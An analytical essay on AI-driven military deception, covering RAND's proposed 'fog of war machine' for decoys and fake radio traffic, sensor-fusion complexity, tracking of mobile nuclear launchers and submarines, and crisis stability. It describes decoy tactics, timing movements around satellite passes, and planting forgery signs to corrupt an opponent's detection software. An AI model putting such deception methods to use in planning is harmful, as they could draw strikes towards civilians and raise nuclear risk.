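Human planners designed the B-2 decoy flight to mislead observers for a single night. In January 2026, researchers at RAND, an American think tank that works closely with the US military, proposed software that would mislead an opponent's sensors continuously. The software, which they call a "fog of war machine", would decide where to put decoys, what false radio traffic to send and when to move real units.

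RAND's researchers argue that combining sensor data is too hard a calculation for any computer to be sure of finishing in time, and that a hider can add confusion more cheaply than a finder can remove it. The computational argument is weaker than it sounds. The economic argument is better, but it depends on what decoys cost and how long they stay convincing.

### From a 2019 essay to the RAND report

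The term comes from *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an essay by two RAND researchers that answered a US government AI commission's call for ideas. Geist and Blumenthal thought AI might help hiders at least as much as finders, whereas American commanders had predicted since the 1990s that computers would soon show them the whole battlefield.

Geist and Blumenthal pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other's results. At the time, the technique was best known for producing photographs of people who didn't exist. They suggested using it to imitate what a sensor records from an important military target. They also saw a use for pictures that make no sense, such as one that spread online in 2019, which looked like a furnished room at first glance but contained no recognisable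 object. An army might arrange decoys, signals and real vehicles to baffle an analyst in the same way.

Geist developed the idea further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book about AI and nuclear war. Insight Turkey's review of the book highlights Geist's term "engineered multistability", which means creating a situation with several reasonable interpretations that the opponent can neither confirm nor rule out. The B-2 decoy flight, by contrast, pushed observers towards one wrong answer.

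Geist also co-wrote the 2026 report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* with Burdette and five others. One of the four competitions is hiding versus finding, and the researchers want the US military to use AI for deception, among other things.

### What the software would do

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the report, compares the proposed AI system to battle-management software. The system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic, time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, and deliberately reveal some real forces. The researchers treat this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the software searches for the plan that would most confuse the opponent within limits such as the number of decoys and the mission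 the real units must still carry out.

Timing movements is the simplest part. Suppose satellites pass over a missile launcher's hiding place every 90 minutes, and the launcher needs 40 minutes to reach the next one. The software can schedule the launcher to leave just after a pass. If the opponent adds satellites and cuts the interval to 30 minutes, the launcher can no longer make the trip unseen. The software might then send out three decoys with it, each on a different road, so that the next image shows four vehicles instead of one.

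Revealing real forces can make an opponent doubt its own methods. A crew might let a satellite photograph a real launcher under a cover that sags like an inflatable decoy. An analyst who rejects it as a fake, then learns that it was real, has reason to doubt every earlier rejection. Geist and Blumenthal similarly suggest putting signs of forgery into genuine radio messages. Software that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, and the planted signs would corrupt those examples.

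Geist and Blumenthal recall that British planners in the Second World War convinced Germany to expect the invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, although they worked "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax". Commanders have often been reluctant to repeat such deceptions because they take resources away from fighting and can do more harm than good if the enemy sees through them. Software could help most by keeping the details of a deception consistent. A decoy launcher with no wheel tracks behind it, or a radio that transmits from a place the unit has supposedly left, can expose a whole plan. A program can check hundreds of objects an hour for such mistakes, more than a small staff can.

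### Why fusion can be hard to compute

The computational argument is that a hider could keep adding ambiguity until the finder's calculation becomes too slow to be useful. The finder has to work out which of many possible arrangements of forces produced the sensor data. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, explains that extra sensors help to rule out wrong arrangements but also make the calculation bigger. Because fusion, the combining of sensor data, is NP-hard in general, the calculation can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

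NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method of solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. If a method takes n³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem takes about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

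The matching stage of fusion can be this hard. With two sensors, it is easy for a computer. If each sensor sees the same ten vehicles, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to pair the observations, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. A third sensor raises the number to (10!)², or about 13 trillion. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that matching is NP-hard with three or more sensors.

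### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Lin objects that commanders may rarely or never face one, and that a nearly optimal answer, which is often much easier to compute, may be good enough.

Real vehicles are usually spread out, which makes matching far easier. Suppose three sensors each observe 99 vehicles. The number of possible matchings, (99!)², has 312 digits. But if the vehicles are in 33 groups of three, many kilometres apart, a truck in one group can't be the truck another sensor saw in a different group at the same moment. The software can therefore solve each group separately. Each group has (3!)² = 36 possible matchings, which leaves 33 × 36 = 1,188 to check. Engineers routinely simplify the problem this way. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes methods that first work out which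 observations could plausibly belong together, and notes that most algorithms find only an approximate solution.

A hider can make this harder by crowding objects together. If six decoys join each group of three, a group has (9!)² possible matchings, and the total rises from 1,188 to about 4.3 trillion. A computer checking a billion a second would take about 72 minutes, and the vehicles could leave in that time. But good software doesn't check every matching. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023) describes a method that replaces the hard problem with a series of two-sensor problems that a computer can solve quickly. It may not find the best match, but an attacker only needs one good enough to aim with.

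Geist and Blumenthal anticipated the point about approximation. Every shortcut relies on assumptions, and a hider who knows them can act to make them false. For example, if the software assumes that vehicles keep to roads, it may lose track of a launcher that drives across a field.

Complexity theory gives them some support. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that even approximating a probability is NP-hard for an arbitrary network of related events. But Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that this result depends on probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They also found a fast method that works as long as no event is vastly more likely in some circumstances than in others. A camera that detects a truck 90% of the time in sunshine and 10% of the time in fog is no obstacle to this method, because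 the ratio is only nine. But a rule that one truck can't be in two places at once involves a probability of zero. Fusion systems have to deal with both kinds of probability, so the theory doesn't establish how difficult inference would be on a real battlefield.

The hider has to schedule a hundred decoys and launchers around satellite passes, fuel and road space, and this kind of problem is often NP-hard too. RAND's proposal depends on software finding a good enough plan anyway. If approximate answers are good enough for the hider, they are probably often good enough for the finder as well.

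Geist has a better argument, which doesn't depend on computing speed. Lin explains that an analyst who receives unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore, and can't get that theory from the data itself. ScienceBlog reports a related point from RAND, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor an opponent owns, more computing power won't help the opponent tell them apart, and neither would a fast way to solve every NP-hard problem.

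### Ten launchers and ninety decoys

Few decoys are that good, so in practice the outcome depends on error rates. Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys. The opponent's software examines all 100 and accepts 90% of the real launchers and 20% of the decoys as targets. It selects 9 launchers and 18 decoys, so two-thirds of its targets are fake.

The table shows what happens when either side improves. The last column assumes that the attacker fires its ten missiles at targets chosen randomly from the list and that every missile hits.

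| Situation | Decoys | Decoys accepted | Real targets selected | False targets selected | Launchers hit by ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 20% | 9 | 18 | about 3 |
| Better software | 90 | 5% | 9 | 4.5 on average | about 7 |
| Better software, more decoys | 360 | 5% | 9 | 18 | about 3 |
| Better software, launchers that look fake | 90 | 5% | 6 | 4.5 on average | about 6 |

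When the share of decoys that the software accepts as real falls from 20% to 5%, the hider must build 270 more decoys, quadrupling the total, to restore the 18 false targets. The finder, however, can copy the improved software to every analyst at almost no cost.

In the last row, crews make the real launchers look more like decoys, so the software accepts only 60% of them and the attacker overlooks four launchers instead of one. This is cheaper because it means altering 10 vehicles instead of building 270, but it does less to protect the launchers that the software selects.

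Whether a decoy is worth its price depends on the weapon it might attract. If the attacker fires at everything the software selects, the average value of the weapons that one decoy wastes is:

wasted value = share of decoys accepted × price of the weapon

If the attacker fires $1 million missiles, each decoy wastes $200,000 on average when the software accepts 20% of decoys, and $50,000 when it accepts 5%. The Ukrainian imitation howitzer costs $1,000, far less than either figure. If the attacker uses $6,000 drones such as the Hornet, the averages fall to $1,200 and $300, so the same decoy would cost more than it wastes at the 5% rate. The formula leaves out the value of the real launchers that survive, which may be far more than the value of the wasted weapons. It also leaves out the crews needed to transport and guard the decoys.

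### The case that finders are winning

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, later wrote that hiding would be far more difficult, if not impossible, in a world turning into "one giant sensor". Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think that a combination of new technologies could make it possible to track even missile launchers and submarines persistently.

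The quarter-century in Fogleman's prediction has passed, and in its last year Ukraine moved more than a hundred attack drones across Russia by truck. The prediction was already old in 1996. According to *The Illusion of Transparency*, the Italian air power theorist Giulio Douhet expected more than 100 years ago that aircraft would end hiding on the battlefield. The failure of these predictions is a reason to distrust sweeping claims, but it is weak evidence about present-day sensors, which are much cheaper and more numerous than those of the 1990s. Large objects at known places, such as an E-3 on a taxiway, are already very hard to hide.

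Software has also changed how well objects can be hidden among others. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 paper from the Australian Department of Defence, rates AI as better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered background, but warns that AI is easy to fool.

In a separate report, RAND researchers studied adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make image-recognition software fail. They found that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because an attacker needs to know a great deal about the software. Combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. These findings weaken the case for the more exotic versions of the fog of war machine, such as generating patterns to defeat a particular detector, but not the case for plain decoys, since the researchers add that simpler methods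 are often cheaper and work better.

Watching for longer is probably the most effective answer to decoys. Suppose the finder observes each object three times and selects only those that the original software accepts every time. If the errors are unrelated, the finder would select 0.8% of decoys (0.2³), or fewer than one of the 90 on average, and still select about seven of the ten launchers. The hider would need 2,250 decoys to restore 18 false targets.

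But if the same decoys fool the camera every time, the finder still has 18 false targets. The finder also has to know that all three observations are of the same object. This is easy with a drone that watches continuously, but if satellite passes are 90 minutes apart, the launchers and decoys may have changed places in a forest between passes.

Continuous observation also makes decoys more expensive. An object that never moves, refuels or meets another vehicle soon looks suspicious, so a decoy that has to last for weeks needs wheels, a heat source and a driver. Software can plan the decoy's movements, but it can't make the vehicle cheap. Painted plastic may be enough against a satellite that passes twice a day, but a decoy that looks convincing in continuous drone footage might cost a large fraction of what a real truck does.

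*Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense*, an article from the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, argues that inflatable decoys, radar reflectors and small jammers are a better investment than drones, because a navy can store them in peacetime, whereas drones quickly become obsolete and need constant upgrades. This is sensible if the decoys only have to work for the first days of a war, but a decoy stored for ten years may have been designed to fool sensors that the opponent no longer uses.

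### Who has the better data

Geist and Blumenthal argue that a hider starts with better data. An army can measure its own launchers from every angle and in any weather, while an opponent has only scarce observations that may be deceptive. Lin adds that the hider can build a simulator of the attack it fears and use it to test countermeasures.

The commercial market strengthens this argument. A brigade can buy a satellite image of its own position and run publicly available detection software on it, much as the Ukrainian manual tells units to fly a drone over their own command posts. It can then improve its decoys until the software identifies them as real equipment. It can't test them against an opponent's secret satellites or unpublished software, so decoys that pass may still fail in war.

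The finder's data also improves as the fighting goes on. Every strike reveals something about its target, because a fueled launcher burns differently from an inflatable one, and captured decoys reveal even more. A finder that labels a few hundred such cases can retrain its software, as Ukraine might with Russia's painted trucks. Decoys are therefore likely to work best early in a war, unless the hider keeps changing them.

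### Trials and legal responsibility

Corn (2026), a former military lawyer, writes in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that generative AI is already being rapidly developed and used for deception, for example to imitate radar and heat signatures. Corn does not describe a trial of a complete system that coordinates decoys, radio traffic and movement. The American exercises with false command posts and "ghost radios" show that small combinations of these can fool an opposing force, but officers designed them by hand for a few sites at a time.

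A useful trial would test the software against a team with its own fusion system, drones and purchased satellite images. It would run for several weeks, so that the team could learn from its mistakes, and would record the shares of real launchers and of decoys that the team judged to be real each day. Another group of planners should place the same number of decoys without the software, to show whether a good result was due to the AI or just to having 90 decoys.

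The trial would also need to record where the mistaken strikes land, because a successful decoy may draw a missile towards civilians. Corn asks who would be legally responsible. Under the Oslo Manual, an experts' guide to the law of armed conflict, anyone who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control. Corn doubts that misleading the enemy's software amounts to control, and notes that treating it as control might excuse attackers from their own duty to check targets. But the manual suggests that the deceiver may still have a duty to take precautions if the harm is foreseeable.

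If engineers program the software only to maximise confusion, it might learn that decoys near apartment blocks are the hardest to examine. Its operators could forbid any site within a fixed distance of homes, but this would leave fewer places for decoys.

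## Mobile nuclear missiles, submarines and stability in a crisis

A country can deter a nuclear attack if it could still retaliate afterward, which is called second-strike capability. Missiles in silos are in known locations and protected by thick concrete, while other weapons survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can disperse across the countryside, and Britain relies entirely on submarines to carry its nuclear weapons.

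An attacker who could find all of a country's mobile nuclear missiles and missile submarines at once might hope to destroy them before the country could fire them. AI makes the search easier, but on public evidence an attempt to disarm Russia or China completely is still very unlikely to succeed. The more immediate danger is that a government will fear such a strike and act recklessly to avoid it.

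### Finding and hitting a launcher

Mobile launchers are easiest to find in garrison, at bases that satellites can photograph repeatedly. Over months, the images can also show which roads the crews use in exercises and which vehicles accompany the launchers. In a crisis, the crews drive the launchers out, hide them under nets, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described these methods in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. Winter-Levy added that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives opponents pictures to train their software on.

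Fetter and Sankaran calculate that darkness and cloud leave camera satellites with a usable view of land only about 30% of the time, so continuous tracking would require radar. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assumed a satellite pass every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft supplementing the satellites. They thought this could be enough to follow launchers in real time, even if the crews used concealment and deception.

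Launcher crews could still move between satellite passes. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher would reach a hiding place ten kilometres away in 15 minutes. The crew would need to know when the satellites would pass overhead, but countries can track reconnaissance satellites from the ground, as Thomson pointed out in *Satellite Vulnerability* (1995). Drones could watch between passes if they survived Russian or Chinese air defences.

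In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile missile launchers. Tracking them required 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could still defeat it. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argues that studies more pessimistic about launchers' survival implicitly assume that crews operate them badly. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li also found that simple countermeasures would undermine a proposed American space radar, but thought China's DF-31 missiles might not survive anyway because the United States had so many warheads.

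Crews can also make a real launcher look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. Even when launchers are not disguised, software that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, for example if it had to examine a million vehicles per launcher.

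An attacker who finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it, and the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere on a 40-kilometre stretch of road, or within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. Doubling its speed doubles the stretch of road and quadruples the area of the circle.

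The attacker could bombard the whole area the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could choose among roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, 50 launchers would require 1,800. Better software can reduce the area by giving a more recent position, but it can't shorten the missile's flight, during which the launcher can keep moving. Updating the target during the flight would help, but the United States has avoided building this into its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

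### Submarines in port and at sea

A missile submarine in port is easy to photograph. If a navy has four and satellite images show three at the pier, the fourth has probably sailed, unless it is under a roof. Fitness-app data from French crews has revealed roughly when their patrols began and ended. None of this shows where a submarine is patrolling, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and searchers have to rely mainly on sound.

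A submarine travelling at 5 knots could be up to 2,200 kilometres from port after ten days. If no land is in the way, the search area is about 15 million square kilometres, roughly 12,000 times as large as the circle around the launcher.

Satellites don't help much in finding submarines. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. The most sensitive magnetic sensors might detect a submarine a few kilometres away. If their range were three kilometres, covering the whole search area at once would take more than half a million sensors.

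AI could help find submarines by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar that would reveal little separately. But navies can add false traces, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own forces can protect them.

Departure data is more useful if the submarine then has to pass through a narrow stretch of sea. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that networks of sensors could give early warning there and in similar places, but that they would need better batteries and smaller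 electronics as well as AI. An attacker would also have to find every submarine, since each may carry as many as 200 warheads.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of finding and destroying each of n launchers, and the outcomes are independent. Then:

chance of destroying all of them = pⁿ

expected survivors = n × (1 − p)

| Chance against each launcher | 50 launchers: chance of destroying all | 50 launchers: expected survivors | 100 launchers: chance of destroying all | 100 launchers: expected survivors |
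|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 8% | 2.5 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | about 61% | 0.5 | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.1 |

Even 95% is ambitious, because it would require, for example, software that finds 98% of the launchers, positions that are still correct 98% of the time when the weapon arrives, and weapons that work 99% of the time.

Strategists disagree about whether a strike that left 2.5 survivors would be a failure. Most academics think it would, because a few nuclear explosions in the attacker's cities would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, an imperfect strike can still be worth preparing, and a rival that knows this has more reason to worry about partial improvements in tracking.

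As with small command posts, the calculation's weakest assumption is that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. Suppose every launcher travels with the same recognisable support vehicle, such as a communications truck. There is a 90% chance that the attacker's software still recognises the truck on the day of the attack, and if it does, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. If the crews have changed the truck in time, that chance falls to 51%. The average chance of destroying each launcher is still 95%, and the expected number of survivors is still 2.5, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8% to about 86%.

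The attacker would also have a one in ten chance of leaving about 25 launchers intact, and couldn't find out beforehand whether the crews had changed the truck. The defender's easiest protection is to vary its trucks, routes and radio habits so that one discovery doesn't expose the whole force. Keeping weapons on both mobile launchers and submarines does the same on a larger scale.

### Whether an AI lead could change the odds

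The United States has studied using AI to detect North Korean preparations for a nuclear missile launch and to track and target the missiles in a crisis, according to Fetter and Sankaran. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, warned that such work was giving several countries a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because of their cost. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and building military equipment by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors in space all at once, while its rival still paid the old prices. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale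 says only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this.

A tenfold saving would reduce MacDonald's estimate for radar satellites to a few tens of billions of dollars, which either country could afford. Small commercial radar satellites do not yet offer that saving for the same coverage. They cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for the military ones that American budget officials studied in 2007, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the coverage of one military satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

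Pimpale's case is weakest for submarines. It relies partly on radar detecting their wakes, which a slow, deep submarine doesn't leave, and partly on lasers that can reach 200 metres down but need clear weather. Pimpale says a threatened country could build more weapons, disrupt its rival's AI or negotiate a treaty, but doesn't discuss cheap ways of hiding on land, such as nets, tunnels and decoys. Nets over roads don't become more expensive as satellites get cheaper, and the RAND proposal would use AI to make decoys more convincing.

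The argument about missile defence is stronger. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead, the attacker destroys 95% of the launchers, and its interceptors stop 90% of the warheads that the survivors fire. Each launcher then has a 0.5% chance of getting a warhead through. The chance that none of the 50 launchers gets a warhead through is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, compared with 8% without the interceptors. If each launcher carries three warheads, that chance falls from 78% to about 51%.

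Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that interceptors could do so well against Russia or China. Missiles can release decoys alongside warheads, and a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor. More generally, they expect deterrence to survive because an attacker would need near-perfect success against submarines, launchers and silos at the same time, without ever having tested the whole plan. They also doubt that a president would fully trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

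Their conclusion depends on defenders adapting in time. If AI improves faster than armed forces can respond, a country could be vulnerable for a time. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors, but might not notice that its opponent had become much better at analysing images it already had. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more worried. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, they think the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

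Militaries can quickly introduce nets, decoys and changes of routine, so launchers are less likely to go through short periods of vulnerability. New submarines take years to build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore seem right about large arsenals that have several ways of hiding. Their case is weaker for a country with only ten launchers, because an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one would have a 60% chance of destroying them all.

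Horowitz thinks the effect of AI depends largely on how secure countries already feel. A government that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to take risks with automation, while one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea's or perhaps Pakistan's, may be more tempted. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves.

A vulnerable government would feel safer with more launchers, but its rivals can't easily tell a larger deterrent from preparations for coercion. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) interprets China's build-up as partly coercive, and cites a Pentagon report that China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. If the United States responded by adding warheads, China would have a reason to build still more launchers.

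### How tracking can make a crisis worse

Fear of being disarmed is strongest before mobile missile launchers leave their garrisons. Suppose a country has 40 launchers in garrison and ten in hiding, and an attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one in garrison and a 95% chance of destroying each one in hiding. The chance of destroying all 50 is about 58%. Once all 50 are in hiding, it drops to 8%. An attacker who sees crews preparing to leave therefore has a reason to strike immediately, and the defender has a reason to send the launchers out at the first sign of trouble.

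Leaving early is also risky. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that a country can disperse mobile missiles and submarines as a clear deterrent signal, but that its opponent may see this as preparation for an attack. As with the Ukrainian troops in Sumy, the movement alone reveals little about intentions.

Shooting down or blinding satellites would also help launchers hide, but it is probably the most dangerous countermeasure. Some of these satellites may also be used to detect a nuclear attack, so the other side could conclude that a first strike was beginning. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a similar risk in attacks on any system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

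A country that no longer trusts that it can hide its nuclear weapons may plan to fire them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of a mistaken launch. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that after radar confirmed a Russian ballistic missile attack, an American president would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch the country's silo-based missiles. Against hypersonic gliders, which fly lower and so appear on radar later, the president would have two minutes at best. Hidden weapons reduce this pressure because they should survive an attack. Other precautions, such as having crews drive nuclear missiles faster or communicate less, can cause accidents even if nobody gives an order to fire.

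False alarms nearly caused disaster long before AI. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at an American base, and at another airfield the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed aircraft took off. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a malfunction. Staff who come to rely on a usually accurate AI system may be less willing to overrule it.

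Tracking software can also overstate its accuracy. An experimental US Air Force system for recognising missiles was right only 25% of the time after testers changed the viewing angle, but it reported 90% confidence. Much smaller errors would matter in a disarming strike. If an attacker believed it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers and the true figure was 95%, it would put its chance of destroying them all at 61% when the real chance was 8%. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

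Private companies could add pressure in a crisis by publishing what they see. MizarVision labelled American aircraft and ships before the Iran war, and a similar company could post pictures of nuclear launchers leaving their garrison. The rival government would probably know already, but it might then face public demands to act when it had planned to respond quietly. If software mislabelled a fuel convoy as launchers, the post might also alarm millions of people before anyone corrected it. Smaller nuclear powers with few satellites of their own would be more likely to depend on such posts.

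### How observation can calm a crisis

The same satellites can show that an opponent is not preparing to attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack. It expects to see preparations, such as submarines leaving port, 90% of the time if the opponent is about to attack and 40% of the time if the opponent is only being cautious. Seeing preparations raises the estimate to 20%. Seeing none lowers it to about 2%, which gives the government a good reason to keep its own launchers in garrison.

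Watching an opponent's nuclear bases provides little reassurance unless it is continuous. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras in space could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. Such limited visibility makes a surprise attack guided only by cameras very hard, but it also leaves long gaps in which an opponent could make preparations. Radar satellites would fill many of the gaps, but they would also help an attacker.

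NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, lists greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of AI and other commercial technologies. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to check whether the warning was real. Large constellations of small satellites would also be hard to destroy, so a country would be less likely to lose its warning system early in a war. Losing one satellite out of hundreds would leave only a small gap, so it may be less likely to look like the beginning of a nuclear attack than losing one of a handful.

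Arms control may benefit most. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited the missiles and bombers that deliver nuclear weapons. To verify a limit on launchers, inspectors need to know how many exist but not where each one is on a given night. Each side could also choose when to show its launchers, for example a few bases at a time, so it never exposed the whole force at once.

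Detecting a treaty violation is also much easier than destroying a country's entire missile force. Suppose a government secretly keeps ten more launchers than a treaty allows, and satellites have a 20% chance of identifying each one during a year. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker with the same 20% chance against each of 50 launchers would have almost no chance of destroying them all. Modest tracking can therefore help enforce a treaty without threatening either side's ability to retaliate.

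### Limits, advance notice and crisis communication

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Such a treaty would be hard to agree because the country in the lead would give up an advantage for no obvious return. But it would benefit if its rival stopped building more missiles or preparing to launch on warning, both of which Pimpale expects a threatened country to do.

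Limiting interceptors looks more practical than limiting tracking, because interceptors are military hardware and a rival can see a large deployment. A low limit on radar satellites would sacrifice much of their stabilising value, since they also monitor floods, ships and treaty compliance. Rivals could at least count the satellites, but a ban on using their images to follow nuclear launchers would be almost impossible to verify because the software could run in any data centre.

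Advance notice of movements would be easier to agree on. Before an exercise, a government could tell its rival that 12 launchers would leave a certain garrison on Tuesday and return by Friday, without revealing their routes. Satellites could confirm both movements. This would make routine movements less alarming, but unannounced ones would stand out more. A government that feared an attack would be unlikely to announce its launchers' departure, so notice would help mainly in the weeks before a crisis becomes severe.

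Satellite companies could delay releasing pictures of nuclear launchers and submarine bases during a crisis, as Planet did with pictures of the Middle East in 2026. A one-day delay would protect most launchers and give experts time to correct false labels. However, a government can influence only some of the companies. A permanent ban would also deprive outside researchers of evidence about growing arsenals.

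The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. They say that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning and intelligence analysis. The agreement does not stop either country from using AI intelligence analysis to find the other's launchers.

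Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War arrangement for accidents between American and Soviet ships. It would give officers a regular forum to explain what a drone or its software had done. Lalwani wants governments to keep channels open for reducing the risk of accidental escalation, and to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that they must develop first. Both ideas would take few resources and wouldn't require the leading country to give up any equipment. In a crisis, an explanation is easier to believe if the other side can check part of it, for instance by watching launchers return to their garrison.
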